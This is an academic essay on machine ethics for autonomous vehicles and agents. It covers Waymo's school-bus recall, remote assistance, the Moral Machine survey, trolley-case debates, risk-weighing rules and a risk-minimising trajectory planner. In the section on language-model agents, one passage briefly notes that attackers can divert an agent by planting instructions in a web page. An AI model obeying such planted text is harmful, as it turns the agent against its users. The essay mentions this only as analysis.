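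Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to the regulator quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so inexperience does not explain the fault. But the cars drove those miles on earlier versions of the software. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers software releases from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November. The dates suggest that an update introduced the problem or made it worse, although they establish only which versions Waymo recalled. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. Waymo reported that no collisions had occurred and that the car's ability to detect people remained intact while it drove past a bus.

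The company released a corrected version in November, but further violations followed. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four in Austin by late January. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not yet show that the fix failed, because the period after the correction may be much longer than the period before it, and most incidents could then fall there even if the rate had dropped. Waymo also says that it has had no citations since March. Still, Waymo's engineers knew the rule and the fault and had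 videos of it, and violations continued after they believed they had corrected it.

Even a familiar hazard such as flooding can be hard to design for, because designers have to anticipate how the car will respond to a particular flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo made operational changes the same day, and its recall covers the company's fifth- and sixth-generation systems as they were before those changes.

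A car can also respond well to something that nobody predicted in detail. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6. Waymo calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, but this estimate comes from its own model and assumes that the driver would have started at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is examining the car's intended behaviour near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Designers cannot predict when a particular child will run out, but they know that this happens near schools and can choose the car's speed accordingly.

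### What autonomy adds

Much of Héder's case applies equally to non-autonomous machines. An ordinary car also has properties that its blueprints don't specify, and engineers know only statistically how fast its parts wear out. Héder also grants that brightly coloured cars may already be safer when people drive them. If a guarantee required a design to specify every detail, manufacturers could not guarantee even a simple product such as a kettle.

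Héder argues that the presence of a driver hides the problem. When a grey car hits someone, a court asks what the driver did, and in theory the car's colour makes no difference. Without a driver, the colour becomes the designer's concern. This explains why responsibility shifts to the designer, but not why the machine's behaviour would be harder to foresee.

A driver can also compensate for what the designers missed. If the brakes feel soft, she leaves more room, and if the road is under water, she turns back. Like the experimenter with the DNA computer, she can notice from outside that something has gone wrong. Her mistakes are also mostly limited to her own car, whereas thousands of cars running the same software release can all make the same mistake when the conditions that trigger it arise, as the school-bus recall illustrates.

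The task also limits what designers can foresee. A kettle's manufacturer decides what the kettle is for and can assume water, a flat surface and mains electricity. Reid holds that a machine is autonomous only so far as it shows what he calls plasticity, the ability to cope socially with "unpredicted and unpredictable future states" of contested, unstructured environments. By that standard, he counted no deployable autonomous systems. If he is right about what autonomy requires, autonomous machines are needed mainly where designers cannot list every situation in advance.

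Designers can still narrow this gap by restricting where and when the system operates. Uber limited its tests in Tempe to routes it had mapped, speeds of 45 mph or less, and weather without heavy rain or snow. Waymo's cars drive without human intervention only inside set geographical areas. Each restriction removes situations that the designers would otherwise have had to foresee, but also makes the machine less useful. Even within a restricted area, the machine still encounters people.

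### Do all moral decisions move to design time?

An incident in Austin casts doubt on Héder's claim that designers must make every moral decision beforehand when there is no driver. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

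A person took part in that decision while the car was operating, so the designers had not made all of it in advance. The car had stopped correctly, and it moved on only after the person gave a wrong answer. Remote assistance therefore weakens Héder's claim about when decisions happen, but it doesn't give designers the foresight he says they lack. They now have to anticipate when the car will request help, what questions it will send, and how often people will answer them wrongly.

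Remote assistance also needs time. A car waiting behind a bus can pause for a reply, but in Tempe the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to consult anyone. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Ben Byford argues that in many domains people cannot react fast enough for their decisions to count as considered, and he gives driverless cars as the obvious example.

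People also make slower decisions while a system is in operation. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. The Austin district told CBS News that the company refused. Whether to keep running a service with a known fault is a moral decision, and Waymo made it with evidence from the street that no designer had when the software was written. Héder contrasts the design stage with the moment of danger and largely leaves out the decisions made in between.

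Researchers in machine ethics reply instead that the machine itself could decide on the spot. Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, wants the robots to make ethical decisions as they work. A designer cannot know in advance what each patient values. An elderly patient, for example, may need company more than quiet. Poulsen would allow such decisions only in limited situations that the designers had set beforehand, and only if the decisions did not interfere with safety.

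Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson hold that a machine can learn an ethical principle from cases on which people agree and apply it to cases nobody foresaw. Their kind of program extracts a rule from numerically scored examples. Suppose the examples are cases in which a patient refuses medicine and a robot must either respect the refusal or alert a nurse. The program might learn to alert the nurse whenever doing so prevents at least two more units of harm than respecting the refusal would. That rule would cover a drug introduced years later, because it refers only to harm and autonomy, not to particular drugs.

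However, the rule can handle the new drug only if it is given the right numbers. In Tempe, no ethical principle would have helped, because the software classified a woman crossing the road as an unknown, stationary object. Learning a principle addresses what would be right in a new case, but Héder worries mainly about whether the machine will describe the case correctly and then act as intended. The Andersons' claim does not settle this. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, credits an earlier medical program by the Andersons with recommendations that people can trace and audit, but finds rule-based systems too rigid for unusual cases and fine distinctions of context.

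Alan Winfield, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that an ethical machine must model itself and others and predict the consequences of what each might do. A machine at the scene has an advantage over its designers because it can observe the actual pedestrian. But its predictions may be wrong, and in Tempe, predicting Herzberg's path was one of the things the system failed to do.

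Héder's claim that every moral decision happens at design time is too strong if a machine can decide on the spot, because its designers then choose how it will decide and the machine works out what to do. His conclusion about foresight still holds, and in one respect is strengthened, because the more a machine decides for itself, the less its designers can know in advance about its actions. The designers may still be responsible for those actions. The Andersons hold that machines lack the qualities that would make them responsible, want to blame the people who design and build them, and would keep humans involved wherever the ethics is in dispute.

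### Agents that deliberate during the task

Language-model agents make deciding on the spot much more practical than it was when Héder wrote. An agent can read an instruction, consider who might be affected and change its plan without anyone first having to express the situation in numbers. Brophy argues that the old standards for moral machines, such as full transparency and strict predictability, do not suit these systems. Their outputs vary, and moral judgement needs some flexibility in any case. He proposes judging them by whether their behaviour consistently agrees with widely accepted moral norms, and by nine other criteria, including openness to correction and sensitivity to context.

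To illustrate the criteria, Brophy invents dilemmas for an autonomous public bus, and he reports that ChatGPT-4o handled them impressively. This is evidence that a model can reason sensibly about a situation once someone has described it, but it is much weaker evidence about an actual bus, which would first have to establish from its sensors what was happening. Brophy accepts that many of his criteria are difficult to measure in open-ended settings and that current tools cannot provide rigorous guarantees.

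The sources of the gap differ in importance for agents that work only through software than for physical machines. Paint is irrelevant, but deception is easier because these agents take in text written by strangers. An attacker can try to divert an agent from its task by putting instructions in a web page, without having to put a sticker on a road sign.

The largest change is in the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Uber's engineers could drive all 11.2 miles of their loop and record the kerbs. Nobody can list in advance everything users will ask an agent to do, or every website, file and program it will encounter. Developers can restrict the agent's tools, much as a robotaxi company restricts its cars to certain streets, and this helps when an action is harmful wherever it occurs. But an agent with permission to send email can use the same tool to send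 a helpful message or a damaging one, depending on what it writes and to whom.

Unlike a car about to hit something, an agent can often wait, so it can ask a person for approval before it deletes a customer's records. The person then depends on the agent to recognise that the step is serious and to describe it accurately. Even an accurate question can get a wrong answer, as the reply from Michigan showed.

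## Moral dilemmas with known outcomes and what they can tell designers

Héder argued that designers cannot directly implement people's answers to trolley cases, because the cases assume a knowledge of outcomes that designers lack. Philosophers disagree about whether the answers can help designers in some other way. In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared academic writing on driverless cars with industry reports and found that trolley problems dominated the academic discussion of ethics, while the companies' reports only alluded to such situations.

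Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sets four conditions for a trolley case involving an automated vehicle:

1. The vehicle must choose one of two actions.
2. It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
3. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties.
4. No action can satisfy the interests of all those parties.

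In a trolley case, the outcome of each choice is known, as when a car can either drive on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. But when a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is hesitating at the kerb, she may or may not step out, and the car can brake lightly, hard or not at all.

Strictly speaking, the "trolley problem" is the puzzle of why people may kill one person to save five in some circumstances but not in others. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) uses the name this way, following the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm. Most people think that a bystander may divert a trolley towards one person to save five, but that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others his organs.

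### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest collection of answers to trolley cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged imaginary crashes. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

In one scenario, a driverless car's brakes suddenly fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers, and a session consists of 13 such choices. The website varied nine factors:

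- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status

A single click reveals little about the visitor's reasons. Someone who spares the passengers in the brake-failure scenario may care about the boy's age, or may think that people who cross against the signal should bear the risk. But because the website kept changing the combinations, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each factor separately. For age, the estimate is

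P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old),

averaged over all the other factors. It came to 0.49. In a straight choice between young and old, a gap of that size means sparing the young about three times in four.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, fit people over less fit people, and high-status people over low-status people, but less strongly. Almost half a million visitors reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any preference. Men, for instance, also preferred to spare women, but less strongly than women did.

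Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine estimates were. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The third was Southern, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*. Among other things, countries differed in how strongly they favoured the young over the old and in whether breaking traffic law counted against a person.

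Awad and colleagues compared their findings with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. One rule forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the strong public preference for sparing the young. The researchers did not claim that governments should simply enact public preferences. They accepted that policymakers might keep such a rule, but warned that they would have to explain it and would face a backlash when a car sacrificed children. They consulted the public because people who reject the principles behind driverless cars may refuse to use them.

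Millions of answers make random error tiny, but they do not correct for who chose to take part. LaCroix points out that such surveys over-represent people in countries with easy internet access.

### When equal treatment is an option

In the main part of the website, visitors had to choose which group the car would kill and could not answer that a person's sex or status should make no difference. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested what happens when people can give that answer.

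Their first study surveyed 2,352 people from roughly representative American and British samples. Some had to say which of two groups a car should save, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. Others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

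Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, to test whether people liked the third option only because its wording didn't mention killing. This time the option described a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent preferred it to spare the law-abiding.

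In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. About 90 per cent chose the first car.

Bigman and Gray reproduced the Moral Machine's results, but their findings suggest that the preferences people express when forced to choose are a poor guide to the policy they want. They ask readers to imagine that the website had made visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars programmed with that bias. Their samples came from only two Western countries, so they can't say how popular equal treatment is elsewhere. But the flaw they found is in the form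 of the question, which was the same in every country.

### From a survey to software

According to LaCroix, Awad has described the survey's original purpose as purely descriptive. Yet Awad, Dsouza and their colleague Iyad Rahwan also worked with Noothigattu and others on a "voting-based system for ethical decision making", which would use the Moral Machine data to automate decisions. Because there is no time to hold a vote just before a crash, the system would rely on opinions that people had already given about other dilemmas. Its inventors did not claim to know which moral principles are correct, and proposed using these combined opinions instead.

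Such a system needs the facts that the website gave its visitors: who is in the road, how old they are, whether they are crossing legally, and who will die on each path. The software in Tempe classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle at some moments and a bicycle at others.

A language model can take the survey without any sensors, because the researcher describes the scene in words. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to each of 75 versions of language models. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest about a trillion. For each model he estimated the effect of the nine factors, as Awad and colleagues had done for people. He then measured how far the model's nine numbers, m₁ to m₉, lay from the human ones, h₁ to h₉:

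D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

A model with the same preferences as the average respondent would score zero. Larger models tended to score closer to zero, with D shrinking roughly in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters. This improvement is slow, since a model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to the human average, especially among smaller models. Takemoto used estimates for commercial models whose makers don't publish the number of parameters.

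A low score means that a model chooses like the average respondent in a forced choice, which may not be what anyone wants from it. If a model gives age no weight, as the German rule requires, its number for age is 0. The human number is 0.49, so the model's distance can't fall below 0.49, however closely it agrees with people about everything else. The measure therefore penalises the equal treatment that most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted. Because the human numbers are a worldwide average, it would also penalise a model that matched the Eastern countries exactly.

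Researchers can compare models' moral verdicts without treating any answer as correct. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems, to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same majority verdict on 79 scenarios. Their agreement on the other 21, many of which moral philosophers also dispute, was close to chance. Switching on reasoning changed a model's verdict on 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Madur wrote the scenarios himself and no panel of ethicists checked them, so the figures may not carry over to other sets. Still, the results show that models can agree on most scenarios while their agreement on the hard cases, where a designer would most want guidance, is close to chance.

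### Agreement is not correctness

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a measure of performance on it. A benchmark for recognising images works because somebody can check whether a picture shows an apple. LaCroix objects that researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark use survey answers in place of moral facts. They measure how closely a machine agrees with a group of people on average, but the fact that most people would make a certain choice does not imply that it is right.

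LaCroix adds that using dilemmas this way mistakes their purpose. Philosophers design a dilemma to be difficult, then alter its details until people's reactions change, to find out what made the difference. They can then conclude that if someone has certain intuitions, a particular principle explains them. In his view, the dilemma itself has no right answer that could be used to grade a machine.

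Philosophers who deny that there are moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that a survey can measure social acceptability, but objects that researchers tend to present it as a measure of ethics. Takemoto, for example, states that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answers and defines his measure as distance from human preferences. But he also writes of "moral judgment quality" and "ethical reliability", and concludes that larger models, or ones that reason at length, are more reliable where ethical failures would be serious. His data support that conclusion only if resembling the survey's respondents makes a model ethically reliable.

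LaCroix claims that moral dilemmas have no right answers, which a utilitarian, for example, would reject. His objection doesn't depend on that claim, because even if there are right answers, a majority can still get them wrong.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives public opinion a different role, arguing that programming cars is a political problem that calls for compromise because people disagree about moral principles. He contrasts this with a trolley case, which asks one person what she would do. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because the public might settle on immoral principles. Others doubt that a website is the right way to consult the public. Nyholm reports John Harris's view that decisions about life and death should come from slow moral and legal deliberation, not from gut reactions to cartoons. Bigman and Gray's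 results give that view some support, since adding a single option changed most people's answers.

### Could a car face such a choice?

Himmelreich also doubts that a car could ever be in a trolley case. As Keeling reports the argument, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a situation where somebody must die, while one moving too fast to avoid killing someone is unlikely to have enough control to decide whom it kills. Rebecca Davnall, in Nyholm's summary, reaches a similar conclusion about cars in working order, arguing that braking hard is always safer than veering off if something is within the car's stopping distance.

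The usual reply is to describe a plausible exception, such as a car crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. Awad and colleagues respond that frequency doesn't matter, because we need to agree on what a car should do even in extremely rare cases. They add that nobody knows how rare these cases are, since drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they faced a dilemma. This answers the claim that trolley cases are rare, but not Himmelreich's point about control. Agreeing on where a car should go doesn't help if the car has lost control of where it is going. His argument is strong against the dilemma as it is typically pictured, though it shows only that trolley cases are unlikely, not that they are impossible.

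For the sake of argument, Keeling grants that cars will never meet a trolley case. The cases could still be relevant, he argues, and he compares them to the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas (R is a constant). The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists. But the law still describes accurately how many real gases behave. If someone heats a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin, for example, the law gives a rise in pressure of 10 per cent, and a real gas will often come very close.

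Trolley cases are idealised in a similar way. They leave out the complications of real life so that we can see which properties of an action affect whether it is permissible. Keeling's example starts from a claim by the psychologist Julian de Freitas and two colleagues that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, a surgeon would be obliged to kill one patient to save five. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. Philippa Foot explained this by arguing that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. The driver of a runaway trolley will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he may kill one person instead of five. The surgeon must not kill the one patient, because he can avoid killing anyone by letting the five die.

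Keeling also gives a version with a car. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. Hitting the motorcyclist would result in fewer deaths, but surely it is permissible for the car to brake. Keeling concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters, and that this is a reason to reject any account on which only avoiding harm matters.

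De Freitas and his colleagues may not hold the view Keeling attributes to them, since calling something the main safety goal does not mean that nothing else is morally relevant. Keeling's example still counts against the view, and an engineer who trained a car only to minimise total injuries would be acting as if the view were true.

The comparison with physics is weak in one respect, because scientists can measure a real gas to find out where the ideal gas law fails, as it does at high pressure, but nobody can measure whether a principle drawn from trolley cases still holds in traffic. Keeling presumes that it does unless we have good reason to think that real cases are radically different. That presumption is reasonable for the claim that a property matters at all. It is less secure for claims about how much the property matters, because a distinction that decides a case where everything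 else is equal might count for little when other considerations are present.

### Known outcomes and risks

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that real crashes differ radically from trolley cases. The bystander at the switch reasons about known facts, while anyone who programs a car must reason about what might happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Nyholm and Smids called these kinds of reasoning "categorically different". A risk of harm differs from a small amount of harm, and inferences that hold for one may not hold for the other.

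Keeling replies by separating two parts of a decision under risk, the probability the car assigns to each possible situation and how good or bad each outcome would be. The value of an outcome depends on whatever matters morally, such as harm, fairness or responsibility. A common rule weights each outcome's value by its probability. Uncertainty changes the weights, but the decision-maker still needs the values. Keeling says that trolley cases help to find these values, and that the same values apply whether or not the outcomes are certain.

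Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility. In traffic, one person's recklessness often causes the danger, and it can seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk. Kamm makes much the same point, noting that people in traffic may not all be equally innocent, as the people on the tracks are. Keeling accepts that trolley cases can't provide the whole answer. But if it matters whether a car kills someone or lets him die, it still matters when recklessness is also relevant.

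Keeling's reply to the point about risk is good but limited. It assumes that everything of moral importance will turn up in cases where the outcomes are certain. Some considerations arise only when outcomes are uncertain, such as whether the people exposed to a danger also benefit from it, whether they agreed to it, and whether anyone took precautions. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include such facts, so his framework can represent them. But someone who studied only trolley cases would have no occasion to notice them.

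The obvious remedy is to change the cases. Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a thought experiment could include a switch with an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley, or specify who will be legally liable. Keeling's definition of a trolley case requires known consequences, so a case with such a switch would not qualify, but philosophers could use it in the same way.

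Nyholm himself now thinks that comparing crashes with trolley cases is bound to be useful, at least indirectly, because working out how they differ helps clarify what matters in a real crash.

### What designers choose between

The designers of autonomous cars would not face trolley problems even if the cars did. Their position differs in several ways besides the lack of foresight that Héder emphasised. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists five features that the legal scholar Barbara Fried found in trolley problems. The decision is made by an individual rather than an institution, and it is made only once. The outcome follows by a short chain of causes, and the individual knows it with certainty. She also has no chance to extend her reasoning to a larger and more varied set of cases. A car company's position differs on all five. As an institution, it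 makes choices about training that affect every car running the software, in situations that arise months later and that it can only partly foresee. Singh concludes that moral quandaries have little to offer research on how autonomous systems can act responsibly.

Basl and Behrends explain that a team training a car cannot add the right answer to one dilemma without changing the rest of the car's behaviour, because the car learns from its training examples as a whole. Suppose two programmers both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half the examples to show unavoidable crashes, so that the car learns to hit the smaller group. The other wants no such examples, because they could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes.

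In a hypothetical example, cars trained without crash examples have two unavoidable crashes a year. Each time they hit a group of five when they could have hit one person, so ten people die. Cars trained on crash examples always hit the one person, but they drive less well and have twelve such crashes a year, so twelve people die. Programmers who want to save the most lives should then choose the first training method, even though it makes the car do the opposite of what they would choose in each crash.

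Basl and Behrends claim only that training could involve such a trade-off, and whether it does is an empirical question. Their argument still adds to Héder's, because even designers who could foresee every crash would have to consider how training a car for one situation changed its behaviour in others. They could accept the conclusion of a trolley case about saving lives and still refuse to build a car that acts on it in the corresponding crash.

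Keeling concedes that the objection to programming cars directly with solutions to trolley cases is decisive. Several philosophers have devised what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's version compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that is best for whoever would be worst off. Suppose that swerving gives the passenger a 40 per cent chance of survival and a pedestrian 95 per cent, while driving on gives them 99 and 20. The lowest chance is 40 per cent if the car swerves and 20 if it doesn't, so the algorithm selects swerving. But in practice even the number of people involved may be uncertain, let alone each person's chance of survival. The algorithm also consists of explicit rules, whereas cars rely heavily on what they have learned from data.

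He defends the other use with a distinction from utilitarian ethics between what makes an action right and how people should decide what to do. A utilitarian may believe that actions are right because they promote well-being, yet advise people not to calculate well-being before they act, because they might do more good by cultivating virtues such as gratitude. Similarly, trolley cases can help establish what would make a car's action right without supplying instructions for the car. The results would go to the engineers, philosophers and others who work out the ethical implications of technical decisions during design.

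Keeling offers Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm as an example of what philosophers could contribute. The principle rules out killing someone merely as a means of saving others. It permits a bystander to divert a trolley away from five people when this will kill one person on the other track, because that person's death does nothing to save the five. But it forbids pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, since the five would survive because his body blocks it. Keeling doesn't defend the principle, but thinks designers should consider ideas of this kind.

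### Using a value without knowing the outcome

Héder's and Keeling's points both hold. Designers can't program a car with people's answers to trolley cases, because a car on the road won't have the knowledge that those answers assume. But they can still use the cases to learn that certain things matter, or that a proposed goal leaves something out. Keeling doesn't explain in much detail how a value found this way becomes a property of a machine.

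Some values are easier to build in than others. A company that wants its cars to ignore social status doesn't have to foresee any crash because, as Bigman and Gray observe, a car can treat people equally by not detecting features such as status. This prevents only deliberate distinctions. A learned detector may still recognise some groups of people less reliably than others, and engineers would have to test for that.

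The difference between doing harm and allowing it is harder to build in. If developers penalised only the total number of injuries during training, they would reward the car for hitting Keeling's motorcyclist. They could apply the lesson of the case directly by adding a heavy penalty for steering or accelerating towards a person. But they would know only how they had trained the car, and would still have to find out how it behaves when it mistakes a motorcyclist for something else.

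Other values concern what happens before a crash. Nyholm recounts a lecture in which the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks many trolley cases deserve the same response. Designers are well placed to respond this way because they choose how fast a car drives past a school. A lower speed makes a forced choice less likely and any collision less severe. It also delays every trip along that road, including the great majority on which no child would have run out.

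## Choosing under risk and when probabilities are unknown

A company that sets how fast its cars drive past a school is deciding how much danger to put children in so that passengers arrive sooner. Driving involves such decisions even when no crash is imminent. A car passing between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, can move away from one only by moving closer to the other. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driving software distributes risk among road users whether or not its designers meant it to.

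In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 specialists in automated driving about an everyday case. A car is stuck behind a cyclist who is riding at half its speed. Its passenger has an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking. Waiting would delay the passenger, while overtaking would put a small risk on the cyclist and anyone coming the other way. The specialists consistently put safety first, but many of their reasons allowed some flexibility about the traffic rule.

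Someone chooses under risk when she doesn't know the outcome but has reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes, as a casino does with a roulette wheel. She faces deep uncertainty when she lacks reliable probabilities. Most proposals for distributing risk on the road assume that the car has usable probabilities.

### Two rules at a crossing

An action's risk to a person is the probability that it harms her multiplied by the severity of the harm. The expected-value rule is to choose the action with the smallest sum of risks to everyone affected. A rival rule is to choose the action that makes the largest risk to any one person as small as possible.

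Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing steps out with probability p, and an approaching car can hold its speed or brake hard. Braking hard protects her, but the car behind may then rear-end the braking car. The numbers in this example are invented and much higher than real ones.

| Action | Pedestrian's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.2p | 0 | 0.2p |
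| Brake hard | 0.02p | 0.001 | 0.02p + 0.001 |

The expected-value rule favours braking when 0.2p is greater than 0.02p + 0.001, which happens when p exceeds about 0.56 per cent. The rival rule compares the largest risk under each option, which is the pedestrian's 0.2p if the car holds its speed and, for small p, the passenger's 0.001 if it brakes, so it favours braking when p exceeds 0.5 per cent.

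The rules give different verdicts when p is between those values. At p = 0.53 per cent, holding speed gives a total of 0.00106, all of it borne by the pedestrian. Braking gives a slightly higher total of 0.00111, but no one's individual risk is above 0.001. To choose between these verdicts, the designers would have to know that p lies in this narrow band. Estimating it to within 0.03 percentage points would take more than 200,000 observations of pedestrians in a similar position, and the designers would have to decide which pedestrians count as similar.

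The band is narrow only because there is one passenger. With four passengers, each facing the same 0.001 risk, the car holds speed under the expected-value rule until p reaches 2.2 per cent, while under the rival rule it still brakes above 0.5 per cent. Over many crossings, the expected-value rule leads to the fewest deaths. The rival rule prevents one person from having to bear a large risk just to spare each of the others a small one. But it ignores how many people are at risk, and would impose a 0.001 risk on each of fifty bus passengers to relieve one pedestrian of a 0.002 risk.

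A real car can also choose more than once. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expected cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process. The car assigns probabilities to the possible states of its surroundings, picks the action with the best expected results over time, observes what happens, and updates the probabilities. At the crossing it could slow slightly and see whether the pedestrian moves. This often makes the choice less stark, though slowing also delays people and surprises drivers behind. Roff notes that exact solutions can be too demanding to compute, so engineers approximate them, and then have no guarantee that the car will choose the best action even by the standard it uses.

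### A planner that weighs risks

The best-known attempt to build such rules into driving software comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths, calculates the risk each path imposes on each road user, and selects the path that minimises a cost function. It repeats this at every time step.

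A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner derives the probability of a collision from how uncertain those predictions are. It estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly from the sudden change in velocity that a collision causes. For road user A hit by B, this is

Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 13 metres per second hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kilograms, her velocity changes by 12.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The planner converts these values into a probability of serious injury using American crash records. It deliberately ignores age and gender.

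Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk are allowed only if no other path is available. A car behind two cyclists, for instance, stays there if overtaking would exceed the limit. Among the remaining paths, the planner adds costs for comfort and travel time to a cost for risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

J_B is the average risk across road users, and J_E is the average difference between their risks. J_M depends on the worst injury the path could cause, however improbable, whereas the rival rule at the crossing takes probability into account. J_R discounts risks to people responsible for the danger, such as someone breaking a traffic rule. The weights w set how much each principle counts.

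Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's own car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced considerably less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the higher risks, because a collision injures them more.

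These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the ethical planner was built to reduce the same calculated risks used to judge it. Simulated crashes are a better check, but there were few of them, and the harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The simulated people didn't react to the car, so the tests avoided the problem Héder raised of a pedestrian who jumps the same way as the car swerves. The tests also left out the responsibility term.

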